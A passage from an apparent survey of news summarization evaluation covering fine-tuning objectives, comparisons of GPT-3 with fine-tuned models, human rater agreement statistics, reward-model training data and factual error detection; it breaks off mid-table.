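Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make the reference summaries as probable as possible, which researchers call maximizing their likelihood. For a reference with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss adds up the penalties for the single tokens:

loss = −[log P(y₁ | source) + log P(y₂ | source, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | source, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The vertical bar means "given". The loss doesn't depend on how serious an error is. Suppose the reference is "Two people died when a plane landed on a beach." If the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.05 because it assigns most of the probability to "Three", the loss rises by 3.0. The loss rises by the same amount if the model gives "plane" a probability of 0.05 because it assigns most of the probability to "aircraft", even though "Three" would make the summary false and "aircraft" would not.

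*Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes two more problems with this objective. First, the model has to give some probability to every reference, including the bad ones. If one reference in ten ended with an invitation to click on a link, the model would minimize its loss by giving such endings a probability of one in ten. Second, during training the model predicts each token from the reference's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from tokens it generated itself. An early mistake can therefore lead it into text unlike its training data.

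Researchers can partly make up for this when they generate summaries. They often use beam search instead of sampling words according to their probabilities. Beam search extends several partial summaries at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability. Lewis and colleagues kept five partial summaries at a time with BART. They also stopped it from using any sequence of three tokens twice, because very probable text tends to repeat itself.

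### Better than the references, level with lead-3

Searching for probable text may help to explain an odd result in SummEval, where the best models got higher ratings than the summaries they had learned to imitate. These are some of the average expert ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Summaries | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail references | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
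| Lead-3 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| See and colleagues' network (2017) | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
| T5 | 4.00 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.23 |
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
| PEGASUS | 4.16 | 4.91 | 4.88 | 4.26 |

(T5 is a pretrained model from 2019 that handles every task as turning one text into another.)

If a fault occurs in only a few references, the model gives it a low probability, and a search for the most probable summary will usually leave it out. Pretraining on better-written text probably also helped. But BART was only about level with lead-3, slightly ahead on relevance and slightly behind on consistency and fluency. OpenAI's raters likewise placed T5 between the references and lead-3, rating its overall quality 5.92 out of 7, although its summaries were almost the same length as the references.

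Fabbri and colleagues traced much of the references' poor coherence to how the dataset was made, by joining separate bullet points into a paragraph. One reference begins, "the incident occurred on april 7 north of poland in the baltic sea", and continues with American and Russian statements about a plane, but never explains what the incident was. The experts gave it 2.0 for coherence and 1.7 for consistency.

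The OpenAI team was surprised that its raters preferred lead-3 to the references, so it examined their judgments. In 20 of 143 cases, the rater scored lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference, while the reference won by a similar margin in only seven. Of those 20 references, 13 omitted a key point of the article. The references are bullet points that journalists often write for readers who have already seen the headline, and the dataset doesn't include headlines. Ten of the 20 added information that was not in the article, which looks invented to a rater. Without these 20 cases, the references would have gained about half a point relative to lead-3.

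Beam search can't remove faults that are common in the references, because the model learns to reproduce them. If many references leave out the news in the headline, the model will leave it out too, and if many contain unsupported details, the model will add its own. The references therefore limit what fine-tuning can achieve, even if the best models score above the average reference.

### GPT-3 against fine-tuned models

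By 2022, researchers could avoid the references altogether by asking a larger model for a summary. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three systems:

- text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. The prompt was the article followed by "Summarize the above article in N sentences."
- BRIO, a fine-tuned model with the best published ROUGE scores on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The study used a separate version for each dataset.
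- T0, a model fine-tuned on prompts for many tasks, including summarization with both datasets.

The models might have seen older articles in training, so the researchers collected 100 new ones from CNN and 100 from the BBC, published between March and June 2022. They asked GPT-3 to summarize each CNN article in three sentences and each BBC article in one, to match the two datasets. BRIO's XSum version had learned from articles without their first sentence, and it failed on about 30 percent of the complete articles, with output such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". The researchers replaced these failures by hand to give BRIO a fair chance.

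They recruited 60 people for each set of articles, Americans for CNN and British residents for the BBC. For each article, three people chose the best and worst of its three summaries, with ties allowed. They gave the raters no definition of a good summary and asked them to go by what they would like to see when browsing the web. The table shows how often a majority picked each system.

| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
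|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

GPT-3 was at least 20 percentage points ahead of the next system on both sets. Raters who disliked BRIO's BBC summaries often mentioned misleading or incorrect information, a known problem with models trained on XSum. Raters complained that T0's CNN summaries were short, missed key points, and included irrelevant details such as long quotations.

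The systems also differed in style. For an article about mortgage rates, BRIO copied the exact average rate and the date. GPT-3 wrote that rates had fallen slightly but were still well above last year's, that many buyers could hardly afford a home, and that the central bank expected to raise interest rates further. GPT-3's summaries were also longer, at about 68 words for CNN compared with 58 for BRIO, which may explain some of the raters' preference for GPT-3. The three raters unanimously chose GPT-3 as the best on fewer than 30 percent of the articles.

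Goyal and colleagues then calculated ROUGE on 500 older articles from each dataset, for which references existed. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

| System | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 28.2 | 36.7 | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| BRIO | 31.4 | 39.2 | 41.0 | – |
| T0 | 28.5 | 34.0 | 35.8 | 21.4 |
| GPT-3 | 24.7 | 28.1 | 20.6 | 22.2 |

GPT-3 had the lowest ROUGE scores on the three datasets whose styles BRIO and T0 had learned, and its scores were lower than those published for lead-3. Deutsch and colleagues had found that ROUGE usually ranks two systems correctly when their scores differ by 5 to 10 points. Here readers preferred GPT-3, even though BRIO led by 7 points on CNN and 20 on XSum. The human votes and the ROUGE scores come from different articles, but the researchers saw no difference in GPT-3's quality between the old and new ones. ROUGE seems to have largely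 measured whether a model had learned the style of the references. Newsroom, in the last column, is the only one of the four datasets that T0 had not trained on, and the only one where T0 scored below GPT-3.

Metrics that need no reference did badly too. Several gave GPT-3 low scores for factual accuracy on every dataset but XSum, although the researchers rarely found errors when they read its summaries. Some of these metrics were trained on the datasets, with the references as examples of correct summaries.

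### How OpenAI had trained the GPT-3 models

Text-davinci-002 had received further training, so GPT-3's success does not show what imitating web text can do by itself. Goyal and colleagues knew only that OpenAI had fine-tuned the previous version on instructions for many tasks, including summarization but apparently not the standard news datasets. OpenAI later described its methods, and the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that text-davinci-002 was trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The model was still learning by imitation, but human ratings had selected some of the text it imitated.

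OpenAI trained the next version, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained it to score well on a reward model, a second model trained to predict raters' judgments. Neither of the two news studies tested this version.

### Model size, instructions and better references

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, separated the effect of model size from that of instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. They tested ten large language models, including plain GPT-3 in three sizes and instruction-tuned versions that they took to be the same sizes. They used the name "Instruct Davinci" for the largest instruction-tuned version, text-davinci-002. They sampled 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Three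 crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful, yes or no, and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. For faithfulness, the table gives the share of yes answers. "Five-shot" means the prompt included five articles with their reference summaries.

| Summaries | CNN/DM faithful | CNN/DM coherent | CNN/DM relevant | XSum faithful | XSum coherent | XSum relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
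| GPT-3, 350 million, zero-shot | 0.29 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 0.26 | 2.03 | 1.90 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, zero-shot | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| Instruction-tuned, 350 million, zero-shot | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 | 0.81 | 3.90 | 3.87 |
| Instruct Davinci, zero-shot | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, five-shot | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 | 0.69 | 4.69 | 4.03 |
| Instruct Davinci, five-shot | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |
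| PEGASUS, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| References | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |

The smallest instruction-tuned model beat the plain GPT-3 model 500 times its size. Text-davinci-002 may also have been pretrained differently from plain GPT-3, since OpenAI assigned it to the later GPT-3.5 series. But the large gap between the two smallest models suggests that instruction tuning mattered most.

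Plain GPT-3 often failed because it didn't follow the instruction. When asked to summarize an article about a pink Hermès handbag on sale for £140,000, it wrote a reasonable paragraph, though it falsely claimed that this was the most expensive handbag in the world, and then added the question "What is the main idea of the article?" This is a plausible continuation of a web page, where questions for students may well follow an article. Including five examples in the prompt removed most of the problem on CNN/DailyMail and raised coherence from 2.65 to 3.95. The model must therefore have learned much of the necessary skill in pretraining, although the examples were reference summaries.

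On XSum, examples made the summaries less faithful. With five reference summaries as examples, Instruct Davinci's faithfulness score fell from 0.97 to 0.77, and plain GPT-3's fell from 0.80 to 0.69. Raters found only 37 percent of the XSum references faithful, because each reference is the article's opening sentence, which often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. Fine-tuning had the same effect on PEGASUS, which scored 0.97 when fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and 0.57 when fine-tuned on XSum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor references make fine-tuned models look worse than necessary, and that the comparison between fine-tuning and prompting remains open until someone trains on better data.

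They also wanted a fairer human standard, so they hired six freelance writers with experience writing blog posts or product descriptions. The writers summarized 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter, and earned $4 per article. Three writers summarized each article. Crowd workers gave their summaries average scores of 0.93 for faithfulness, 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance. The averages for the original references were 0.64, 3.59 and 3.45.

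Better references also made ROUGE a better measure of faithfulness. With the original XSum references, the system-level correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was −0.27, so systems with higher scores tended to be less faithful. With the freelancers' summaries as references, the correlation was clearly positive.

Six raters compared 100 pairs of summaries, one by a freelancer and one by Instruct Davinci, without knowing which was which. The researchers matched the lengths at just over 50 words by asking the model for 25, because it always ran over the limit. Overall, the raters liked the human and model summaries equally. They judged the more abstractive summary more informative only 51.1 percent of the time, although the researchers had expected rewording to fit more facts into the same space.

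Instruct Davinci's summaries were easy to tell apart from the freelance writers' by style. The passages it copied from the article averaged about 12 words, while the freelancers' averaged two, and the freelancers never copied a whole sentence. Text-davinci-002 had seemed abstractive next to BRIO's CNN summaries, but compared with the freelancers it was still largely rearranging the article's own words.

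Although the overall result was even, the raters differed widely, with some consistently favoring the freelancers and others the model. Their agreement on overall preference was 0.07, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One rater was also one of the freelance writers. This person wrote highly abstractive summaries, but in the comparison they chose the model's more extractive ones 57 percent of the time. Even a model that imitated this rater's writing perfectly would not reliably have produced the summaries the rater preferred.

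## How far human raters agree about summaries

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer. This percentage means little unless one also knows how often they would agree by chance. Two people who flip coins to choose between two summaries agree half the time, and two who pick at random from four summaries agree a quarter of the time. A common correction puts both cases on the same scale:

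corrected agreement = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Raters who compared summaries by freelance writers and Instruct Davinci scored 0.07 on a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and random answers give about 0. They therefore agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

Many summarization studies report Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and for scores as well as choices. It starts from disagreement:

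alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how often two ratings would differ if someone drew them at random from the pool of all ratings. Suppose two raters judge whether each of ten summaries is faithful, and they agree on eight:

| Summaries | Both say yes | Both say no | Split | Agreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
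| Half good, half bad | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Nearly all good | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 0.19 | −0.06 |

In the lower row, 18 of the 20 ratings are yes. Two people who each said yes at random nine times out of ten would agree 82 percent of the time, so the raters' 80 percent agreement is no evidence that they noticed the same faults.

For scores on a scale, alpha can also penalize large differences more than small ones. This matters in *LOOMSUM* (2026), a study of summaries of long documents with tables, because when its three raters disagreed, they usually differed by two points or more. They gave identical scores on 69 to 75 percent of claims, depending on the quality they were judging, and scores within one point of each other on only 75 to 81 percent.

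### OpenAI's figures from 2019 and 2020

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers had raters from the data company Scale AI pick the best of four summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters chose between two. The raw agreement percentages from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly, but the corrected ones can, at least roughly.

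| Who agreed with whom on TL;DR | Options | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: authors with each other | 4 | about 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| 2019: authors with hired raters | 4 | 46% (or 38%) | 25% | 0.28 (or 0.17) |
| 2020: researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 2020: hired raters with researchers | 2 | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| 2020: hired raters with each other | 2 | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |

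The 2019 paper gives conflicting figures for how often the hired raters agreed with the authors. The main text gives 46 percent, but a table in the appendix gives 38 percent and lists 46 percent as the rate at which hired raters agreed with each other. The main text's figure may come from the wrong row of the table. With either figure, the hired raters agreed with the authors much less often than the authors agreed with each other.

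By 2020 this gap had closed. The hired raters agreed with the researchers slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another, but the margins of error (2 and 4 points) are too wide to draw much from the difference. After the correction, the researchers' agreement among themselves was almost the same in both years. Although they had designed the task and thought about it for months, they still chose different summaries in about a quarter of pairs. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because the 2020 figures leave out comparisons in which either person was indifferent.

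Agreement also depended on how hard the pair was to judge. Researchers agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries were sampled from the same trained model, and about 80 percent of the time on the easiest, where one summary came from a weaker model and the other from the Reddit user. When they discussed the pairs, agreement rose to about 95 percent.

Taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If each rater had independently matched the researchers 72 percent of the time on every pair, a vote of three would have matched them about 81 percent of the time. The actual gain was smaller, so some of the disagreement was not random error that a vote cancels out. Everyone may have chosen almost at random on some pairs, or the raters may have shared preferences that the researchers did not have.

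### Why one pair splits raters and another doesn't

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) includes two pairs of summaries from OpenAI's data that each received 22 votes. In the first pair, both summaries are about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip across the US or go somewhere new, and the vote split 11 to 11. The second pair is about a woman dating a married man who still lives with his wife. One summary contains the confusing sentence "This is not what friends see when they look at me". The other says clearly that her friends don't support her, and it received all 22 votes.

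The road-trip summaries are so similar that the choice between them hardly matters. In the wedding-dress example, the summaries differ a lot, but raters still split four to three between the broader one and the accurate one.

Only nine of the 21 possible pairs among these seven raters agree. This 43 percent agreement is the lowest possible for seven raters choosing between two options. If a researcher had asked three randomly chosen raters from this group to vote, the broader summary would have had a 63 percent chance of beating the accurate one.

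OpenAI's instructions ranked essence above accuracy, which favors the broader summary but does not settle the choice. Scoring the qualities separately would not have settled it either, because someone would still have to decide how many points of coverage are worth a point of accuracy. On the researchers' seven-point scales, a summary that states anything not in the post can score at most 5 for accuracy, and the example given for a coverage score of 4 is a summary that leaves out an important piece of information.

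### Crowd workers and experts

For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues had five crowd workers and three experts rate summaries under the same instructions. The experts had all written about summarization, two in academic papers and one in a senior thesis. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts, both below what the researchers considered acceptable. The crowd workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts' average scores.

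One article was about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. The experts gave a well-written summary of it 5 on all four qualities, while the crowd workers' averages were between 3.4 and 3.8. Another summary contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5 for consistency with the source. The crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2, apparently treating the repetition as partly a factual problem. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that the crowd workers had let an overall impression determine all four scores.

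Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalyzed the data and found that this can't be the main explanation. If it were, the crowd's overall impression should at least have matched the experts', but the correlation was only 0.07. Each crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers were not answering at random. Yet differences between the summarization systems explained only about 1 percent of the variation in the crowd's scores, as much as one would expect by chance, compared with 18 to 34 percent for the experts.

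Even unusual tastes would not easily explain this result, because some of the 16 systems were much worse than others, and five people who agreed with one another should have noticed. A clerical error could produce the same pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the same article, the workers would still agree with one another, but their scores would have no relation to the systems or to the experts' scores. Narayanan's checks would not detect this error. The cause remains unknown, and Narayanan warns against concluding that the crowd workers did poor work, because the two groups also followed different procedures.

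Only the experts had a second round of scoring. They reviewed scores that differed from another expert's by more than two points, and they could see each other's scores as they did so. In most of these cases, one expert disagreed with the other two. Alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after this round.

The higher agreement could reflect either better judgment or conformity. An expert who had overlooked a repeated phrase would now find it, but an expert who was right and alone faced the same pressure to reconsider. Alpha would rise in either case. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure might pull scores toward the average, and encouraged the experts to remain critical. OpenAI's 95 percent agreement after discussion could also reflect either better judgment or conformity.

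Two pieces of evidence suggest that the second round did not simply make the experts conform. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that alpha in the final data was 0.80 for consistency but only 0.40 for relevance. Conformity alone would probably have raised both, but experts can check consistency against the article, while relevance is largely a matter of opinion. The experts' scores also correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of a language model that Narayanan used as a judge without giving it anyone's ratings. A stronger test would be to have new experts score the summaries independently and see whether their scores are closer to those from the first round or the second.

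### Noise, taste and skill

A percentage of agreement doesn't separate noise, differences in taste and lack of skill. A noisy rater would answer differently on another day, so averaging several answers helps. Raters with different tastes would each give the same answer again, and averaging their answers produces a compromise that may suit nobody. An unskilled rater misses something that a careful reader would find, and needs training or replacing.

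Researchers can measure noise in raters' choices by showing each person the same pair of summaries twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that subtracting the rate at which raters reverse their own choices from the rate at which two raters disagree gives the share of disagreement due to lasting differences between them. For example, if two raters disagree on 28 percent of pairs and each reverses his own choice on 20 percent, lasting differences account for 8 percentage points. OpenAI's figures compare only different people, so they don't allow this calculation. Repeating pairs also doesn't separate taste from skill, since a rater who always overlooks the same kind of error is still consistent.

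Raters' general taste in summaries may affect their scores more than the content of the article does. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers score summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5, once without seeing the article and once with it. Across 12 systems, average scores with and without the article correlated at 0.93, and workers strongly favored longer summaries in both cases. When the researchers examined four workers individually, the workers' scores with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own scores without it, but at only 0.19 with other people's scores with it. This comparison of individual workers is weak evidence because it used only about 20 examples per worker.

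*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for a small group of bad raters who caused most of the inconsistency in a dataset of judgments about harm, and did not find one. Inconsistency varied gradually from person to person. Similarly, when OpenAI left out the raters of summaries who agreed least with the others, its reward model did not improve. *NUTMEG* (2025) instead uses information about which group each rater belongs to, to try to remove individual errors while keeping systematic disagreements between groups.

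### Training and selecting raters

The raters' agreement with the researchers rose between 2019 and 2020 after OpenAI changed how it worked with them. New raters completed paid training, in which they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They discussed difficult pairs in a chat room and sometimes in video calls with the researchers. The researchers also dismissed the lowest performers.

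This training probably made the raters more careful, and it certainly taught them what the researchers liked. OpenAI wanted raters to learn this because its team had defined a good summary by its own judgment. A study of what general readers prefer would have to avoid such training.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reports some of the highest agreement for scores on a scale, with alphas between 0.70 and 0.84. The study gave 787 people a qualifying test and kept the 167 whose scores correlated at 0.65 or more with an expert's on every quality. It then sent reminders whenever alpha fell below 0.70, and excluded raters whose scores drifted too far from the others' before calculating the final figures. The alphas therefore show how much raters agree when they are selected and managed for agreement, not how much educated readers agree in general.

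### Asking a narrower question

Liu and colleagues instead made the ratings less subjective. For their benchmark, RoSE, they had crowd workers check summaries for facts from the reference, as Bhandari and colleagues had done for REALSumm. Each item to check, called an atomic content unit, stated a single fact with only the context needed to understand it. "The bank sued the insurer over unpaid claims" might become "The bank sued the insurer" and "The lawsuit was over unpaid claims". A summary's score was the share of units it contained.

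Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was about 0.75. When workers from the same pool instead scored summaries from 1 to 5, alpha was 0.35 without the article, 0.22 with the article, and 0.27 when they compared the summary with the reference. The higher agreement is therefore mainly due to the question rather than to better raters.

Raters also score systems differently when asked the narrower question. Across systems, the length-adjusted unit scores had a correlation of −0.09 with the scores workers gave after reading the article. In a separate comparison of four models, GPT-3 came first when workers judged summaries against the article and last on atomic content units. As with REALSumm, the unit scores depend on how good the references are. Liu and colleagues note that high agreement does not guarantee correctness, and that people may still differ over how to write the units.

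Even with reliable ratings, a study can miss a real difference between systems if it covers too few articles. Evaluations typically cover 50 to 100. Liu and colleagues estimated that, for two systems one to two ROUGE-1 points apart, a study of 100 articles would detect a real difference only about 20 percent of the time, and a study of 500 about half the time.

In 2019, the OpenAI team proposed another narrow task, asking raters to describe a problem with a summary instead of choosing the best summary. Two raters who disagree about which problem is worst might still agree that both problems are real. But they may not find the same problems. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same summaries, and their marks overlapped with an F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.34.

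### Is more agreement always better?

The pairs that all raters agree on may not be the most useful for training a reward model, because they often contain an obvious fault. Gooding and Mansoor tested this by training a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's data: pairs with high agreement, pairs with low agreement, a mix of levels, and a random sample. They then tested how well each model predicted raters' choices on 1,267 other pairs. The model trained on the mixed set was the most accurate, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was the least accurate.

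They also had the models score the SummEval summaries and compared the resulting rankings of systems with the experts' rankings, using Kendall's tau:

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

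The mixed set did best on coherence and relevance, where the SummEval experts disagreed most, but it did much worse than the high-agreement set on consistency. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model trained only on easy pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. They also suggest that people should spend their time on the harder pairs and use programs to generate the obvious ones.

The case for a deliberate mix over a random sample is weaker. The two sets had similar levels of agreement, and the random one did better on two of the four qualities. The test pairs were also a random sample, which would favor training data with a similar range. Still, the results show that selecting only disputed pairs is harmful and that discarding all of them can lose useful information. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that choices their raters felt unsure about helped the reward model less than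 confident ones but were still worth including.

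## Factual errors and why raters miss them

Raters agree more about whether a summary is faithful than about whether it is relevant, but they can still all miss the same error. Researchers often call unfaithful content hallucination, and they divide it into intrinsic errors, which misstate information from the source, and extrinsic errors, which add information the source does not contain.

Kryściński and colleagues give an example of an intrinsic error. A teacher named Brady Olson stopped a 16-year-old student who had opened fire at a school, but in a model's summary, Olson opened fire. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an extrinsic error. The article was about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and one model called him Nigel, a name that isn't in the article. Extrinsic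 content can also be true. The BBC's own one-sentence summary dated the election to 2016, which was correct but not in the article.

The first estimates of how often summaries contain errors were around 30 percent. *Faithful to the Original* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examined a leading neural network that turned the first sentence of a news story into a headline, and reported made-up facts in nearly 30 percent of its outputs. In one story, the UN refugee agency had pulled out of a plan to return refugees to northwest Bosnia, but the network wrote that the agency had pulled out of Bosnia. This headline still scored 57 on ROUGE-1. Two years later, Kryściński and colleagues checked 200 summaries by abstractive models and found factual errors in 60 of them.

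### Unsupported content in XSum summaries

Maynez and colleagues took 500 articles from XSum and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, the reference and one from each of four models. They trained raters in two pilot studies to mark unsupported words and ignore every other aspect of quality. Three raters then marked each of the 2,500 summaries. The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one word that all three raters marked.

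| Summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Unsupported but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues' network | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| Narayan and colleagues' network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S, pretrained | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| References | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | – |

(A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models.)

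The references contained unsupported content about as often as the models' summaries did, because the references are the articles' original opening sentences. The journalists knew the facts they added, but a model trained on the references learns to add similar details without having the correct information.

For the last column, raters used Wikipedia and Google to check 1,869 model summaries that contained unsupported content. Across the four models, only about 7 percent of these summaries were true. Pretraining helped, but even for BertS2S the figure was only about 11 percent. A summary counted as true only if all of its information was true, so the others could still contain correct added details. Another model, for example, correctly added the year 2016 to the story about the London election but renamed the candidate Zac Goldwin.

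Maynez and colleagues also tested which automatic scores tracked the raters' judgments of faithfulness. Spearman's correlation, which compares how two measures rank the same items, was between 0.16 and 0.20 for the three versions of ROUGE and 0.19 for BERTScore. It was 0.43 for an entailment score, which is a trained model's estimate of how likely the summary is to follow from the article. The unreliable references put ROUGE at a disadvantage. The summary in which "Nigel Goldsmith" had already been elected mayor scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, above that model's average of 30.0.

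A program could get a high entailment score by copying the article's first sentence, but the score was still useful for choosing among the four models' summaries. Choosing this way raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5 percent, compared with 26.9 percent for BertS2S alone, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9.

The way researchers ask raters about faithfulness seems to affect how many errors they find. Crowd workers in Zhang and colleagues' later study gave yes-or-no answers and called 37 percent of the XSum references faithful. Maynez and colleagues' trained raters left only 23 percent unmarked, even though all the raters had to agree before a summary counted as unfaithful. The two studies used different samples, so the comparison is rough.

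### Searching for something that isn't there

A rater can confirm a true claim by finding one passage that supports it. To reject an unsupported claim, the rater has to search the whole source, and has to do so again for each such claim. A tired or hurried rater will probably accept a claim that sounds familiar. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) cites earlier work that needed ten or more crowd workers to reach some consensus on whether a summary was consistent with its source.

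*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested how much people miss in 96 summaries of short stories from Reddit. Language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 wrote the summaries. The stories averaged 767 words, short enough to read in a few minutes, but workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk still called 97 percent of the summaries faithful. Workers on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, accepted 64 percent. The researchers themselves accepted about half (the paper gives 45 percent in one place and 55 percent in another).

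Subbiah and colleagues then had three Upwork freelancers judge every sentence separately and explain each error they found. The freelancers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.85, which most studies would take as a sign of reliable labels. They found 35 unfaithful summaries, but adding the errors found by two other checking methods raised the total to 60. In one story, for example, a man turns the main character down and his husband then insults her, but the summary attributes both actions to the same man. Three of the researchers had spent about ten hours on their own check, including discussion of every disagreement, and still missed 17 of the 60.

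Omissions are harder to notice because the summary contains no false statements. The sentence "A light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal" is a faithful summary of the BBC article about the accident at Caparica, but it leaves out two deaths. A rater would notice this only after reading the article or a competing summary that mentioned the deaths.

### Assertive wording

Confident writing also makes errors less noticeable. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions by several language models. In the first experiment, one group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 texts and another group checked them for ten types of error, not including omissions. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of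 the source lowered it much less.

Workers' general impressions probably influenced their error checks too. The researchers sometimes showed them a text that answered a different prompt, and they marked these texts as factually wrong more often, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the texts with instructions that the crowd workers did not see. One told the model to be cautious and uncertain, and another to be authoritative and persuasive. The workers checked all the texts for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300. The table shows the percentage of texts in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

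| Tone | Misrepresents source: crowd | Misrepresents source: researchers | Factually wrong: crowd | Factually wrong: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Normal | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, where the crowd workers found the fewest. The crowd workers reported factual errors at 57 percent of the researchers' rate on cautious texts, 21 percent on normal ones and 9 percent on assertive ones. These ratios are not exact detection rates, because the crowd workers may have flagged some correct statements. The sample of 300 covered five conditions, two of which varied the vocabulary instead of the tone, so each of the researchers' percentages comes from about 60 texts. That is too few to be sure that the assertive texts really contained more errors than the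 normal ones. But the crowd workers reported about half as many errors in the assertive texts as in the normal ones, and nothing in the researchers' check suggests that the assertive texts were more accurate.

Texts that seemed more assertive tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness may raise the ratings, or good texts may sound more confident.

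### Labels for whole summaries

Raters may also notice an error and forgive it. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* tested whether human labels follow this rule. Suppose a summary has two faithful sentences, scored 1 each, and one unfaithful sentence, scored 0. The rule gives the summary the lowest score, 0. A rater who judges by overall impression acts more as if averaging the scores, which gives 0.67, and accepts the summary.

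Since most benchmarks have only one human label per summary, the study had five language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters judge each sentence. It measured how closely the human labels correlated with the minimum and the mean of each model's sentence judgments. The table gives the correlations for the largest model. The next column gives the percentage of summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models objected to at least one sentence. The last column shows how many of the sentences that all five rejected were unfaithful, according to a manual review of up to 25 such summaries per benchmark.

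| Benchmark | Summaries | Minimum | Mean | Suspicious | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
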